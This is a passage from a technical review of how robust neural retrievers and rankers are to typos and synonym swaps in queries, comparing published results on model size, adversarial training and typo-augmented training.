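Word swaps also lowered the scores of newer models. When OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 re-ranked passages that BM25 had found with the clean query, its score on ANTIQUE fell from 0.37 to 0.35 with nearest-word swaps and to 0.29 with WordNet swaps.

Different rankers also tend to fail on different queries when the wording changes. On ANTIQUE, Penha and colleagues measured the correlation between two rankers' score changes across queries. For BM25 and T5, it was 0.51 for typos and 0.32 for paraphrases, which include synonym swaps. Even BERT and T5 agreed less on paraphrases (0.66) than on typos (0.80). One likely reason is that a typo removes information for every ranker, whereas the effect of a new word depends on what each network has learned about it.

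### Evidence from 2026

Replacing query words with synonyms can have opposite effects on two retrievers of similar size and quality. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* tested this on BRIGHT, a collection of about 1,400 real queries that take several steps of reasoning to match with the right document. They include questions from StackExchange forums, programming problems and mathematical questions. For each query, a program replaced one to three words with WordNet synonyms. In a separate test, it inserted one or two unrelated words. The scores below are nDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100.

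| Retriever | Clean | Synonyms | Unrelated words inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonIR | 24.1 | 18.7 | 19.8 |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 23.3 | 24.5 | 24.3 |

ReasonIR, an 8-billion-parameter retriever trained on artificial queries that require reasoning, lost 22% of its score under synonym substitution. GTE-Qwen2, a general-purpose retriever with 7 billion parameters, gained 5%. BGE, a much smaller dense retriever, lost 1% to 2%.

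The study doesn't describe any check that the swaps preserved meaning, and many probably didn't, since WordNet swaps often fail to. That could explain why a retriever loses quality, but not why ReasonIR lost so much more than GTE-Qwen2 under the same kind of swap.

The study's explanation is that ReasonIR was trained on carefully structured queries and handles unfamiliar word patterns poorly, while Qwen2 was pre-trained on so much varied text that it can tolerate the noise. No experiment tested this directly, but the results for inserted words are consistent with it. Inserting words lowered ReasonIR's score by 18%, nearly as much as substituting synonyms, even though the query kept all its original words. ReasonIR may therefore be sensitive to any edit of a query, whatever the new word means. Rewording the whole query separated the four retrievers less than swapping or inserting single words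 did.

The study also suggests that some swaps gave GTE-Qwen2 useful extra search terms. This is possible, but synonyms raised its score by 1.2 points and unrelated words raised it by 1.0, so the gain is weak evidence that synonyms in particular help.

Mekonnen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Decoding?*, tested a different kind of system, a generative retriever. Instead of comparing the query with stored vectors, it is a language model that writes out the identifier of a document, one token at a time. The system they tested, PAG, works in two stages:

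1. It gives a weight to each entry in a vocabulary, depending on the query. Every passage has a stored set of 64 entries, and its planning score is the sum of their weights. PAG keeps the 1,000 passages with the highest planning scores.
2. It then writes identifiers of eight tokens, keeping only the 100 best partial identifiers at each step. Each partial identifier p gets the score s(p) + b(p). Here s(p) is the language model's own score, and b(p) is the highest planning score among the 1,000 passages whose identifiers begin with p, or 0 if there are none.

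A synonym can push the beginning of the relevant passage's identifier out of the best 100, and the system can't return to it once it drops out. It can do this by changing the weights in the first stage, so that the passage gets a smaller bonus or none. It also changes the language model's own scores in the second stage.

Mekonnen and colleagues generated five sets of altered queries, each with a different random seed, and averaged the results. TREC DL'19 and TREC DL'20 are the 2019 and 2020 editions of the same test.

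| Queries | TREC DL'19, nDCG@10 | TREC DL'20, nDCG@10 | MS MARCO development, MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.669 | 0.621 | 0.362 |
| Words reordered | 0.654 | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| Synonyms | 0.526 | 0.508 | 0.268 |
| Misspellings | 0.452 | 0.461 | 0.215 |

Synonyms reduced the system's performance by 21% on TREC DL'19, 18% on TREC DL'20 and 26% on MS MARCO. Misspellings reduced it by 32%, 26% and 41% on the same datasets.

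To see how much of this came from the planning stage, Mekonnen and colleagues compared the 100 passages with the highest planning scores before and after each change. On TREC DL'19, 44% of these passages stayed the same after a synonym swap, 37% after a misspelling and 80% after reordering. When the researchers reran the altered queries with the planning scores from the clean ones, PAG recovered only 0.026 of the 0.143 it had lost to synonym swaps, because the language model was still generating identifiers from the altered query.

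Synonym substitution reduced the performance of three recent dense retrievers in the same study by about 16% to 22%, and that of PAG and another generative retriever by about 18% to 30%.

Mekonnen and colleagues call all their changes "intent-preserving" but describe no manual check of the synonyms. In the reproduction by Hagen and colleagues, which used hand-checked swaps on the same TREC DL'19 queries, BERT and T5 lost at most 11%. This would fit with some of PAG's 21% loss coming from synonyms that changed a query's meaning, but the comparison is rough because PAG is a different kind of system.

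### Query length

Replacing one word changes a larger share of a short query than of a long one. Penha and colleagues use this to explain why a typo lowered nDCG@10 by only 0.08 on ANTIQUE, about a third of the loss on TREC DL'19, where queries average 5.5 words. Li and colleagues also partly attribute differences between collections to query length. Queries in HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, average nearly 18 words, about three times as many as in MS MARCO.

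Hagen and colleagues warn against drawing this conclusion from a comparison of two collections, which also differ in their documents and relevance labels. In their own synonym tests, T5 lost 15% on ANTIQUE with WordNet swaps and nothing on TREC DL'19, although the ANTIQUE queries are almost twice as long. This is weak evidence against the length explanation, because TREC DL'19 had only 16 valid swaps.

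*Out of Style* (2025) reports a related test. Rewriting queries in a different style, for example to make them less grammatical or harder to read, lowered the share of relevant passages in the top five. The size of the loss did not follow how much longer or shorter the rewriting made the query. This does not settle whether the original query's length matters either, because the comparison used the change in length.

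BRIGHT's queries are often whole forum posts, and their average length ranges from 92 to 819 tokens across tasks. Three replaced words would be only about 3% of a 92-token query, while one word is about 18% of a typical TREC DL'19 query. Synonyms hardly affected BGE and GTE-Qwen2 on BRIGHT, which should be true of every retriever if query length were the main factor. But ReasonIR lost 22%, about as much as PAG lost on TREC DL'19.

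Length may still protect a retriever that attends to the whole query, and a few of the replaced words may have been the most important ones. But the same long queries did not protect ReasonIR, so a retriever's training probably matters at least as much as query length.

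## How model size affects robustness

Even without special training, the best large retrievers lose far less to typos than BERT-sized ones. Larger language models train on more text, some of it full of typos, and have more layers in which to recover a misspelled word, which may explain the difference. But some large retrievers handle typos no better than much smaller models, and size has made little visible difference on synonym swaps.

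### Eight retrievers on four collections

Li and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of recent dense retrievers, covering eight models. Contriever and BGE-M3 follow the older BERT design, and the other six are built on large language models. Of these, Qwen3, Linq and GTE are general-purpose, while ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed specialise in queries that require reasoning.

Li and colleagues tested on the MS MARCO development queries, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FiQA (questions about finance). They either added one typo to each query, using the generators of Zhuang and Zuccon, or replaced one word with a synonym, using the methods of Penha and colleagues. They repeated everything with five random seeds and averaged the results.

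The table shows the typo results on MS MARCO, with nDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is calculated from the two before it. ReasonIR is missing because the study has only a plot of its result, with no number stated.

| Retriever | Parameters | Clean score | Drop rate with a typo | Score with a typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 110 million | 40.7 | about 42% | 24 |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 38.4 | about 17% | 32 |
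| DIVER | 4 billion | 31.4 | about 27% | 23 |
| Linq | 7 billion | 44.9 | 6–12% | 40–42 |
| GTE | 7 billion | 46.0 | 6–12% | 40–43 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 43.7 | 6–12% | 38–41 |
| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 32.3 | about 27% | 24 |

The three general-purpose models are clearly the most robust, but the order of the models by robustness does not follow their size. ReasonEmbed has over 70 times as many parameters as Contriever, yet they score about the same on misspelled queries. BGE-M3 has a fraction of the parameters of DIVER and ReasonEmbed, but it lost a smaller share of its score and scored well above both.

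The differences were smaller on the other collections. On Natural Questions, Contriever again did worst but lost only about 24%. On FiQA, the models differed less and the results varied more between seeds, so they are weak evidence of which model is more robust.

With synonym swaps, all the retrievers had drop rates between 22% and 27% on MS MARCO. A synonym did about twice as much damage as a typo, or more, to Qwen3, Linq and GTE, but less damage than a typo to Contriever.

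Some of this synonym damage probably comes from bad swaps. Li and colleagues describe no check that the new queries kept their meaning, and one of their own examples turns "when did the apple iphone se come out" into "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". Penha and colleagues checked swaps made this way by hand and rejected many of them. A swap that changes a query's meaning hurts good and bad retrievers alike, because both then retrieve documents for a different question. The narrow range of 22% to 27% may therefore partly reflect bad swaps, which would hide some of any advantage larger models have.

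### One family in three sizes

Retrievers from different developers differ in much more than size, including training data and network design. The Qwen3 embedding models allow a cleaner comparison of sizes. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each built on a Qwen3 language model of the same size.

In the tests by Li and colleagues, larger versions of a model were generally more robust. On Natural Questions, a typo lowered the 0.6-billion-parameter model's score by 17.4% and the 8-billion-parameter model's by 10.1%. Larger versions also tended to lose less when query words were replaced with synonyms or stopwords were removed. Size helped less when words were reordered or the whole query was paraphrased, and the benefit varied between collections.

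The trend had exceptions. In one test, Li and colleagues added 50 passages to the collection, each optimised to appear in the results for as many queries as possible. On Natural Questions, the 4-billion-parameter model was slightly more robust to this attack than the 8-billion-parameter one. They call the evidence preliminary because it comes from a single model family.

Even where robustness improved with size, the improvement required many more parameters. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, was thirteen times the size of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and still lost a tenth of its score to one typo.

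### Percentages and points

Ranking quality on clean text also improves with size. *Scaling Laws For Dense Retrieval* (2024) found that the test loss of fine-tuned retrievers falls steadily as the models grow. *Qwen3 Embedding* reports that its 8-billion-parameter re-ranker beats the 0.6-billion one by 3.0 points across several tasks. Higher clean scores affect measured robustness because the drop rate is a share of the clean score. A 4-point loss is a 10% drop for a ranker that scores 40 on clean text, but a 5% drop for one that scores 80.

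*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can change the conclusion. It tested three families of general language models on reading, reasoning, mathematics and translation tasks in up to 12 languages. Typos were put into 10% of the words, imitating the slips people make on each language's keyboard. The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned models, averaged over tasks and languages. The points lost are calculated from the other figures.

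| Family | Parameters | Score with typos | Drop rate | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 21.5 | 9.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 48.5 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 59.1 | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 16.3 | 9.5% | 1.7 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 29.2 | 7.9% | 2.5 |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 36.8 | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 27.9 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 44.5 | 8.2% | 4.0 |
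| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 47.2 | 5.7% | 2.9 |

As the Gemma models grew, their drop rate fell from 9.9% to 3.7% because the clean score rose from about 24 to about 61. The smallest and largest models lost almost the same number of points, so the lower drop rate does not indicate a large gain in robustness. OLMo shows the same pattern. For Qwen3, neither the drop rate nor the number of points lost improved with size.

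If the scores are read roughly as percentages of correct answers, the small Gemma lost about one in ten of its correct answers to typos and the large one lost about one in 27, so someone who relies on the large model's answers is better protected. But both models lost about the same number of questions to typos, so scaling up did not reduce the total harm.

The averages also include languages in which typos hurt much more than in English. Across the Gemma models, the English score was slightly higher with typos (57.5) than without (56.4), while the Russian score fell by 11.9% and the Bengali score by 10.6%. Typos may therefore affect English search queries differently from the average, especially since these queries are much shorter than the texts in this study.

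Among the retrievers, if GTE lost 22% to 27% of its MS MARCO score to a synonym swap, it lost 10 to 12 points, compared with 7 to 8 for DIVER. GTE lost more points only because its clean score was higher. Even with a 27% loss, it would score about 34, above DIVER's clean score of 31.4.

### A small model as steady as a large one

Hagen and colleagues extended their reproduction of the Penha experiments to five embedding models. The largest was E5-Mistral, with 7 billion parameters. SBERT, AnglE and CharacterBERT are much smaller BERT-type models, and the fifth was OpenAI's ada-002. Each model re-ranked about 1,000 passages retrieved with the clean query, so first-stage errors could not affect the result. The queries came from the hand-checked set.

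The test included three kinds of typo: swapped neighbouring letters, random letters and adjacent keys. The table averages the three.

| Model | TREC DL'19, clean | TREC DL'19, typo | Drop rate | ANTIQUE, clean | ANTIQUE, typo | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.70 | 0.56 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 23% |
| AnglE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 20% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 16% |
| ada-002 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 14% | 0.37 | 0.31 | 16% |
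| E5-Mistral | 0.69 | 0.63 | 9% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 9% |
| CharacterBERT | 0.64 | 0.58 | 9% | 0.29 | 0.26 | 10% |

E5-Mistral was the most robust model over all kinds of query change combined, but typos still hurt its performance. Its losses on ANTIQUE were statistically significant for all three kinds of typo. On the much smaller TREC DL'19, none of the losses were significant, although the average drop rate was the same.

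CharacterBERT is a small fraction of E5-Mistral's size but had the same drop rates. It reads characters instead of word pieces, and its developers had trained it on misspelled queries, whereas E5-Mistral had no special training for typos. But E5-Mistral is the better ranker. On ANTIQUE, it scored higher on queries with a typo (0.37) than CharacterBERT did on queries without one (0.29).

CharacterBERT's advantage did not extend to other changes. It was slightly less robust than SBERT to rewording, reordering and keyword-style queries.

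The study also measured how far each change moved the query vector. Raw cosine similarity is hard to compare between models, because some give high similarity to any two texts. Hagen and colleagues therefore rescaled it:

adjusted similarity = (cos(v, v′) − μ) / (1 − μ)

Here v and v′ are the vectors of the original and altered query, and μ is the model's average similarity for two random texts. A score of 0 means the two queries are no more alike than random texts, and 1 means their vectors are identical. For a typical misspelled query, E5-Mistral's similarity was only slightly lower than CharacterBERT's, but it varied more, so some typos moved E5-Mistral's vector much further.

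The largest model had no clear lead on synonyms. With WordNet swaps on ANTIQUE, E5-Mistral, AnglE and CharacterBERT each lost about 17%, though only AnglE's loss was statistically significant. With nearest-word swaps, E5-Mistral lost 2% and AnglE lost nothing. These swaps had passed a manual check, so this supports the view that size helps less with synonyms than with typos.

### Crowded vectors

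Size may explain only part of the difference in robustness between retrievers. Of three other properties that Li and colleagues tested, the best predictor was how crowded a model's vectors are, measured as the average cosine similarity between 100,000 random pairs of passages. In a crowded space, even unrelated passages have similar vectors, so many of them get nearly the same score for a query. A small shift in the query vector is then probably enough to change their order.

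Models with more crowded vectors lost more performance under both typos and synonym substitution. The correlation between crowding and drop rate was 0.91 for typos and 0.97 for synonyms on MS MARCO, and 0.92 and 0.85 on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.71, at or just short of the usual threshold for significance.

The correlations rest on only seven retrievers, since the researchers left out Contriever, whose scores also depend on the length of the vectors. The 0.97 for synonyms is also less impressive than it sounds, because the drop rates on MS MARCO differed by no more than five percentage points. The other two candidates did worse, and neither consistently predicted robustness to typos or synonyms. One measured how evenly the vectors use all their dimensions. The other was the average spectral norm of the network's weight matrices, which indicates how strongly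 a layer can magnify a change in its input.

To test whether crowded passage vectors make a retriever fragile, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 retriever on MS MARCO with an added penalty for similar passage vectors. On FiQA, the penalty reduced average similarity from 0.801 to 0.139, while nDCG@10 stayed at 35.5. But the model did not become consistently more robust to any of the five kinds of query change. Crowded vectors may therefore be a warning sign of fragility without causing it.

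A second experiment tested whether the direction of attention affects robustness. GTE, the most consistently stable retriever in the study, lets each token attend to the words after it as well as before it, unlike most retrievers built on generative models. The researchers converted the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 retriever to this design and fine-tuned it on MS MARCO, but again found no consistent gain. They suggest that the conversion may need much more pre-training to work, so attention could still be a factor. GTE's developers have not published enough about its training to determine why it is stable.

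### Why size alone is not enough

The usual training loss for a dense retriever contains nothing that rewards stability. Sun, Long and colleagues (2025), in *DIVER*, give it in this form:

loss = −log( exp(s(q, d⁺)) / ( exp(s(q, d⁺)) + Σ exp(s(q, d⁻)) ) )

Here, s is the similarity score, q is the query, d⁺ is its relevant passage, and the sum runs over irrelevant passages d⁻. The loss falls as the relevant passage's score rises relative to the others. Because the formula doesn't include misspelled copies of the query, two models that score every training query identically have the same loss, even if one ranks passages almost at random after a typo. A larger model can therefore reduce this loss further without becoming more robust.

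Misspelled queries in the training data would change that, but the standard collections contain few of them. Hagen and colleagues contrast this with real web search, citing an estimate that up to 26% of queries contain typos. A larger model from the same family also usually has the same tokenizer, so a misspelled word is split into the same pieces as in the smaller model.

A large model does bring its pre-training, which often includes noisy web text. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that this exposure matters when they compared their realistic typos with random edits. With typos in 40% of the words, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 42.7 on school mathematics problems with realistic typos and 26.0 with random ones. They suggest that the model's pre-training data already included similar human typos. The comparison doesn't prove this, because realistic typos may also be easier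 to read.

Later training does not necessarily preserve or extend this benefit. In the same study, instruction tuning raised the models' scores on clean text but did not make them more robust. On the mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48 to 33 when 40% of the words had typos.

DIVER is the clearest example of how a specialised retriever can be less robust than the family it comes from. Sun and colleagues built it by fine-tuning the general-purpose 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model with the loss above. They used roughly 220,000 examples, more than half from mathematical problem-solving and most of the rest from medicine, and describe no training on misspelled queries. DIVER lost about 27% to a typo on MS MARCO, whereas the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 retriever lost at most 12%. DIVER's smaller size probably explains little of that gap, because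 even the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost only 17.4% on Natural Questions.

ReasonEmbed, also based on Qwen3, has 8 billion parameters, the same as the largest Qwen3 retriever, and lost about 27% as well. It is less clear in this case that fine-tuning removed an existing strength, because ReasonEmbed builds on the Qwen3 language model and may never have had the broad retrieval training that the Qwen3 embedding models received.

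Specialisation also made these models worse on clean queries outside their field, an effect Li and colleagues call a "specialization tax". ReasonEmbed had the best average on BRIGHT, a benchmark of reasoning-heavy queries, but scored only 48.5 on finding duplicate Quora questions, where every other dense retriever in the study scored at least 81.

### Scaling with and without adversarial training

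If models lack robustness because their training doesn't teach it, larger models should benefit more from their size once they are trained for it. Two studies tested this with adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to give the right output on the attacked texts.

Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, trained BERT retrievers with between 0.5 and 82 million parameters. Their measure was a loss based on how well a model picks the relevant passage from among 256 random ones. For clean text, the loss closely followed a simple law:

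L(f) = (M / |f|)^μ + δ

Here |f| is the number of parameters, and M and μ are constants fitted to the data. The loss δ remains however large the model is. Increasing the model's size helps more when μ is larger.

In the robustness test, important words in passages ranked between 100 and 1,000 for a query were replaced with synonyms chosen to push the passages up the ranking. These swaps are worst-case and change the passages rather than the queries. With standard training, larger models tended to do better, but the results fluctuated too much to fit a scaling law. Adversarial training improved robustness at every model size, and the results then fit a scaling law well. The fit explained 91% of the variation with model size and over 99% of the variation with the amount of training data.

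Under standard training, increasing model size helped clean ranking more than robustness, but after adversarial training the order reversed. With standard training, Liu and colleagues estimated μ at 0.10 for robustness and 0.38 for clean ranking. Given plenty of training data, doubling the model would then remove about 7% of the avoidable loss on the robustness tests and 23% on clean text. After adversarial training, μ was 1.14 for worst-case swaps and 0.87 for clean text, so doubling the model would remove about 55% and 45%. The two pairs of figures are not directly comparable, because the first also counts performance on unfamiliar collections as robustness.

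Liu and colleagues conclude that robustness generally depends more on the amount of training data than on model size. They estimate that improving both robustness and clean quality by 10% over a strong 7-billion-parameter retriever would take a model of about 175 billion parameters and ten times as much training data. This estimate needs caution because the largest model they tested was about 85 times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter retriever.

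*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) covered a much wider range of model sizes, from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters in the Pythia family and up to 14 billion in Qwen2.5. The models mostly classified texts, for example as spam or not. The main attack used a search to find ten meaningless tokens that made the model give the wrong answer when added to the end of a text. This is far from an ordinary typo, so the results apply to rankers only by analogy. The study's robustness measure avoids the problem with clean scores because it counts only the texts that a model classified correctly before the attack.

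Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. The effect of size also varied by task for Qwen2.5 models. On two tasks made from the kind of human preference data used to train reward models, size seemed to improve robustness in judging harmlessness but did not clearly improve it in judging helpfulness.

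Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to below 20% after five rounds of training on about 1,000 examples each. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness. Large models that started out more robust than smaller ones stayed so, but training did not widen the gap.

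The protection also depended on how closely a new attack resembled the one used in training. Howe and colleagues trained models against tokens added at the end of a text, then tested them with the tokens inserted 90% of the way through. Larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

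## Training on queries with added typos

Typos are easier to train against than worst-case attacks, because a program can generate them at random instead of searching for the most harmful one. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* traces training on added typos to a 2018 study of machine translation, in which researchers identified the misspellings that hurt a translation system most and added similar ones to its training data. Zhuang and Zuccon applied the idea to dense retrievers and cross-encoders in 2021 and called it "typos-aware training".

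### The algorithm

Each time a query comes up in training, the program does the following:

1. It tosses a fair coin.
2. On heads, it leaves the query unchanged.
3. On tails, it picks one of the five typo generators (insert, delete, substitute, swap neighbours, adjacent key) with equal probability and applies it to one random word of more than three letters.
4. It trains the ranker on the resulting query, with the same relevant passage as before.

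If a passage is relevant to "search typo", the ranker also learns that it is relevant to "search tyop". Training adds no typos to the passages.

The misspelled query replaces the clean one, so training takes no more steps than before. Each time a query comes up, the program decides again at random whether to add a typo. Zhuang and Zuccon trained their dense retriever for 210,000 steps with 26 queries per step, which gives at least about 5.5 million examples from about 503,000 training queries. If the examples cover the queries evenly, each query appears about eleven times or more, roughly half the time with a typo, and the typo is usually different each time.

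Averaged over the coin tosses, the loss for a query q is

expected loss(q) = ½ · ℓ(q) + ½ · (1/5) · Σ E[ ℓ(g(q)) ]

Here ℓ is the ordinary ranking loss, the sum runs over the five generators g, and E averages over the random choice of word and letter. Each generator has a weight of ½ × 1/5 = 1/10, so each kind of typo is added to about 10% of the training queries.

To make this loss small, a ranker must score the relevant passage above the irrelevant ones for both the clean query and its misspelled versions. It can do this by giving each passage the same score for every version of the query, but it doesn't have to, because no term in the loss compares the clean query's scores with the misspelled query's scores. The loss therefore demands less than Zhuang and Zuccon suggest when they write that the training forces the models to learn to be invariant to typos.

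An example with the kind of loss they used for the dense retriever, a pairwise hinge loss, makes the difference clear:

ℓ(q) = max(0, m − s(q, d⁺) + s(q, d⁻))

The loss is zero once the relevant passage d⁺ outscores the irrelevant passage d⁻ by at least the margin m. Suppose the margin is 1, and the two passages score 8 and 3 for the clean query but 5 and 3.9 for the misspelled one. Both losses are zero, so training doesn't correct the drop in the lead from 5 to 1.1. In a real search, the relevant passage competes with millions of others. A third passage that scores 6 for both queries would rank below the relevant passage for the clean query but above it for the misspelled one.

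Because the loss is an average, the ranker can do badly on hard typos, such as those in rare names, if it does well enough on other queries. Adding typos also makes a few labels wrong. If a random letter change turns "search typo" into "search type", the ranker is still trained to treat the original query's passage as the right answer.

### Results on MS MARCO

Zhuang and Zuccon trained each ranker twice with identical settings, once on clean queries and once with a coin toss deciding whether each query got a typo. The table shows MRR@10 on the development queries. The typo score is the average over the five typo generators.

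| | Dense retriever, standard | Dense retriever, augmented | Cross-encoder, standard | Cross-encoder, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean queries | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.379 | 0.374 |
| Queries with a typo | 0.141 | 0.219 | 0.250 | 0.289 |
| Drop rate | 52.3% | 27.0% | 34.0% | 22.7% |

Augmentation raised the dense retriever's score on misspelled queries by more than half, and the clean scores barely moved. The small differences on clean queries were not statistically significant, while the gains on misspelled ones were significant for both rankers and every kind of typo. (The paper's prose gives the dense retriever's new drop as 24.3%, but that figure is the standard retriever's loss of Recall@1000. The scores in the table give 27.0%.)

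After training on queries with added typos, the dense retriever still lost 52% as much to a typo as the standard version did (0.081 versus 0.155), and the cross-encoder lost 66% as much (0.085 versus 0.129).

Augmentation helped the dense retriever most on queries with inserted letters, where it gained 0.085, and least on queries with deleted letters, where it gained 0.063. Deletions had done the least damage without augmentation, so the augmented scores were close together, between 0.214 and 0.225.

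The dense retriever's Recall@1000 on misspelled queries rose from 0.712 to 0.857, so the share of these queries whose relevant passage was missing from the first thousand results fell from about 29% to 14%. For the real typo "sydeny climate", the relevant passage moved from outside the first thousand to rank 127. Someone who reads only ten results still wouldn't see it, but a re-ranker could now move it up.

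It is harder to tell how much the cross-encoder itself learned. It re-ranks what a dense retriever found, and Zhuang and Zuccon do not state whether the augmented cross-encoder got its candidates from the standard retriever or the augmented one. The two cases lead to opposite conclusions. Dividing MRR@10 by the first stage's recall, as in the earlier estimate, gives these scores:

- clean queries: 0.374 / 0.940 = 0.398
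- misspelled queries, candidates from the augmented retriever: 0.289 / 0.857 = 0.337
- misspelled queries, candidates from the standard retriever: 0.289 / 0.712 = 0.406

If the candidates came from the augmented retriever, the cross-encoder still lost about 15% to typos, no better than the 13% estimated earlier for the standard version. The whole gain could then have come from the better retriever. If the candidates came from the standard retriever, the cross-encoder lost nothing to typos on queries whose relevant passage was among the candidates. The first case seems more likely, since a developer would normally augment both stages, but the published figures don't show which retriever was used. The 15% estimate is also rough, because the extra passages that the augmented retriever finds probably belong to queries with worse typos.

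### Repeat experiments

Two later studies tested the same coin-toss augmentation on other dense retrievers. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas generated typos their own way, taking some from a dictionary of common misspellings. Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, kept the five typo generators but used a retriever that scored better on clean queries. They had also trained it on irrelevant passages that are hard to tell from relevant ones. The table gives MRR@10 on MS MARCO. The last column is the loss after augmentation divided by the loss before it.

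| Study | Clean, before | Typo, before | Clean, after | Typo, after | Share of loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Zuccon | 0.296 | 0.141 | 0.300 | 0.219 | 52% |
| Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas | 0.281 | 0.151 | 0.283 | 0.220 | 48% |
| Tasawong and colleagues | 0.331 | 0.143 | 0.334 | 0.227 | 57% |

Adding random typos to the training queries recovers about half of the effectiveness lost to typos on MS MARCO and does not reduce effectiveness on clean queries. The results agree well across three separately trained retrievers. A stronger retriever did not benefit more from the added typos.

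Augmentation worked better on Natural Questions than on MS MARCO. For misspelled questions, the share with an answer in the top five passages rose from 49.5% to 60.7%, leaving only about a third of the loss caused by typos. For correctly spelled questions, the share fell slightly, from 67.3% to 66.5%. Question length may explain the better result, though the two collections differ in other ways too. Natural Questions averages nine words per question, compared with six in MS MARCO, so the model has more correctly spelled words to rely on when one is misspelled.

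Augmentation recovers less of the lost retrieval performance when the typo is in an important word. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas evaluated the augmented retriever on their three MS MARCO test sets without retraining it.

| Where the typos fall | MRR@10, standard | MRR@10, augmented | Share of loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.151 | 0.220 | 48% |
| Words other than stopwords | 0.118 | 0.185 | 60% |
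| Words shared with the relevant passage | 0.105 | 0.165 | 67% |

The gain is nearly the same in each row, at 0.06 to 0.07, but the loss from typos grows. The shared words are mostly names. A retriever can learn that "presidnet" means "president" because that word is common, but for a name that never comes up in training, it has to rely on whatever it has learned about typos in general.

### Learned sparse retrievers

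Zhuang, Mao and Zuccon (2022), in *Robustness of Neural Rankers to Typos*, found that typos badly hurt both dense and learned sparse retrievers. Training on queries with added typos helped the dense retrievers but lowered the effectiveness of the sparse ones.

The likely reason is the form of the sparse vector. SPLADE gives each vocabulary entry j a weight, which *Latent Terms* (2026) writes as

w_j(x) = max over i of log(1 + ReLU( MLM(h_i)_j ))

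In this formula, h_i is the network's internal vector for the i-th token of the text x. MLM is the part of BERT that predicts a hidden word, and MLM(h_i)_j is its score for vocabulary entry j at that position. ReLU turns negative scores into zero. A passage's relevance score is the sum, over all vocabulary entries, of the passage's weight times the query's weight.

The tokenizer splits the misspelled query word "infromation" into in, fr, oma and tion. In a sparse retriever, a passage about information has a large weight on the vocabulary entry "information", so the query must have one there too, even though it no longer contains that token. The model has to give weight to the right entry out of about 30,000. A dense retriever has an easier task because the positions in its vector have no fixed meaning, so training only has to move the vector for the four pieces close to those of the right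 passages.

If a sparse retriever can't guess the intended word, it can still reduce its training loss by putting weight on "fr" and "oma" in the passages, so that they match the misspelled query. But those pieces also occur in other words, so the passages would then match unrelated queries, including clean ones. According to *Latent Terms*, SPLADE needs an explicit penalty during training to keep most weights at zero. This penalty also discourages the retriever from guessing many possible words. The same paper notes that SPLADE is sensitive to the choice of tokenizer, which is consistent with this explanation.

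This explanation is an inference from how the two designs work. Inspecting the weights could test it by showing whether augmentation raises the weight of the intended word or only the weights of the fragments.

### How many typos, and in which queries

Developers who use augmentation have to decide what share of the queries to misspell. Zhuang and Zuccon tested only 50%. If the share is p, the clean loss gets weight 1 − p and the typo loss gets weight p, so a larger share should make the ranker more robust to typos but somewhat worse on clean queries. At 50%, the drop in clean quality was too small to measure. Real users misspell far fewer than half of their queries. Lin, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Relevance of Embedding-based Retrieval at Walmart*, put the share in online shopping at roughly 13%, but they also misspell half of the training queries.

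In *QE-RAG*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead put errors in 20% of the HotpotQA questions they used to fine-tune a BGE retriever, which finds passages for a language model to answer from. The errors include swaps between letters that look alike, as when software misreads handwriting. In a preliminary test, they left the question misspelled but gave the language model the passages that the correct spelling would have retrieved. Its answers improved, so a retriever that copes with typos is useful even if nobody corrects the question.

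Recipes also differ in the number of typos per query. Zhuang and Zuccon alter exactly one word, while Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas give each word a 20% chance of a typo. Under the second recipe, a six-word query gets 1.2 typos on average. If the draws are independent, about a quarter of such queries stay clean and about a third get two or more typos. Both recipes removed about half of the loss, so the exact number does not seem to matter much. But each study tested its retriever on the same kind of typos it had trained on, which favours its own recipe.

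A developer can also train the ranker on several misspelled versions of a query in a single step. Tasawong and colleagues varied the number of versions from 1 to 60, using a method that adds loss terms to tie the misspelled queries to the clean one.

| Misspelled versions per query | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, typo | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.334 | 0.251 | 18 hours |
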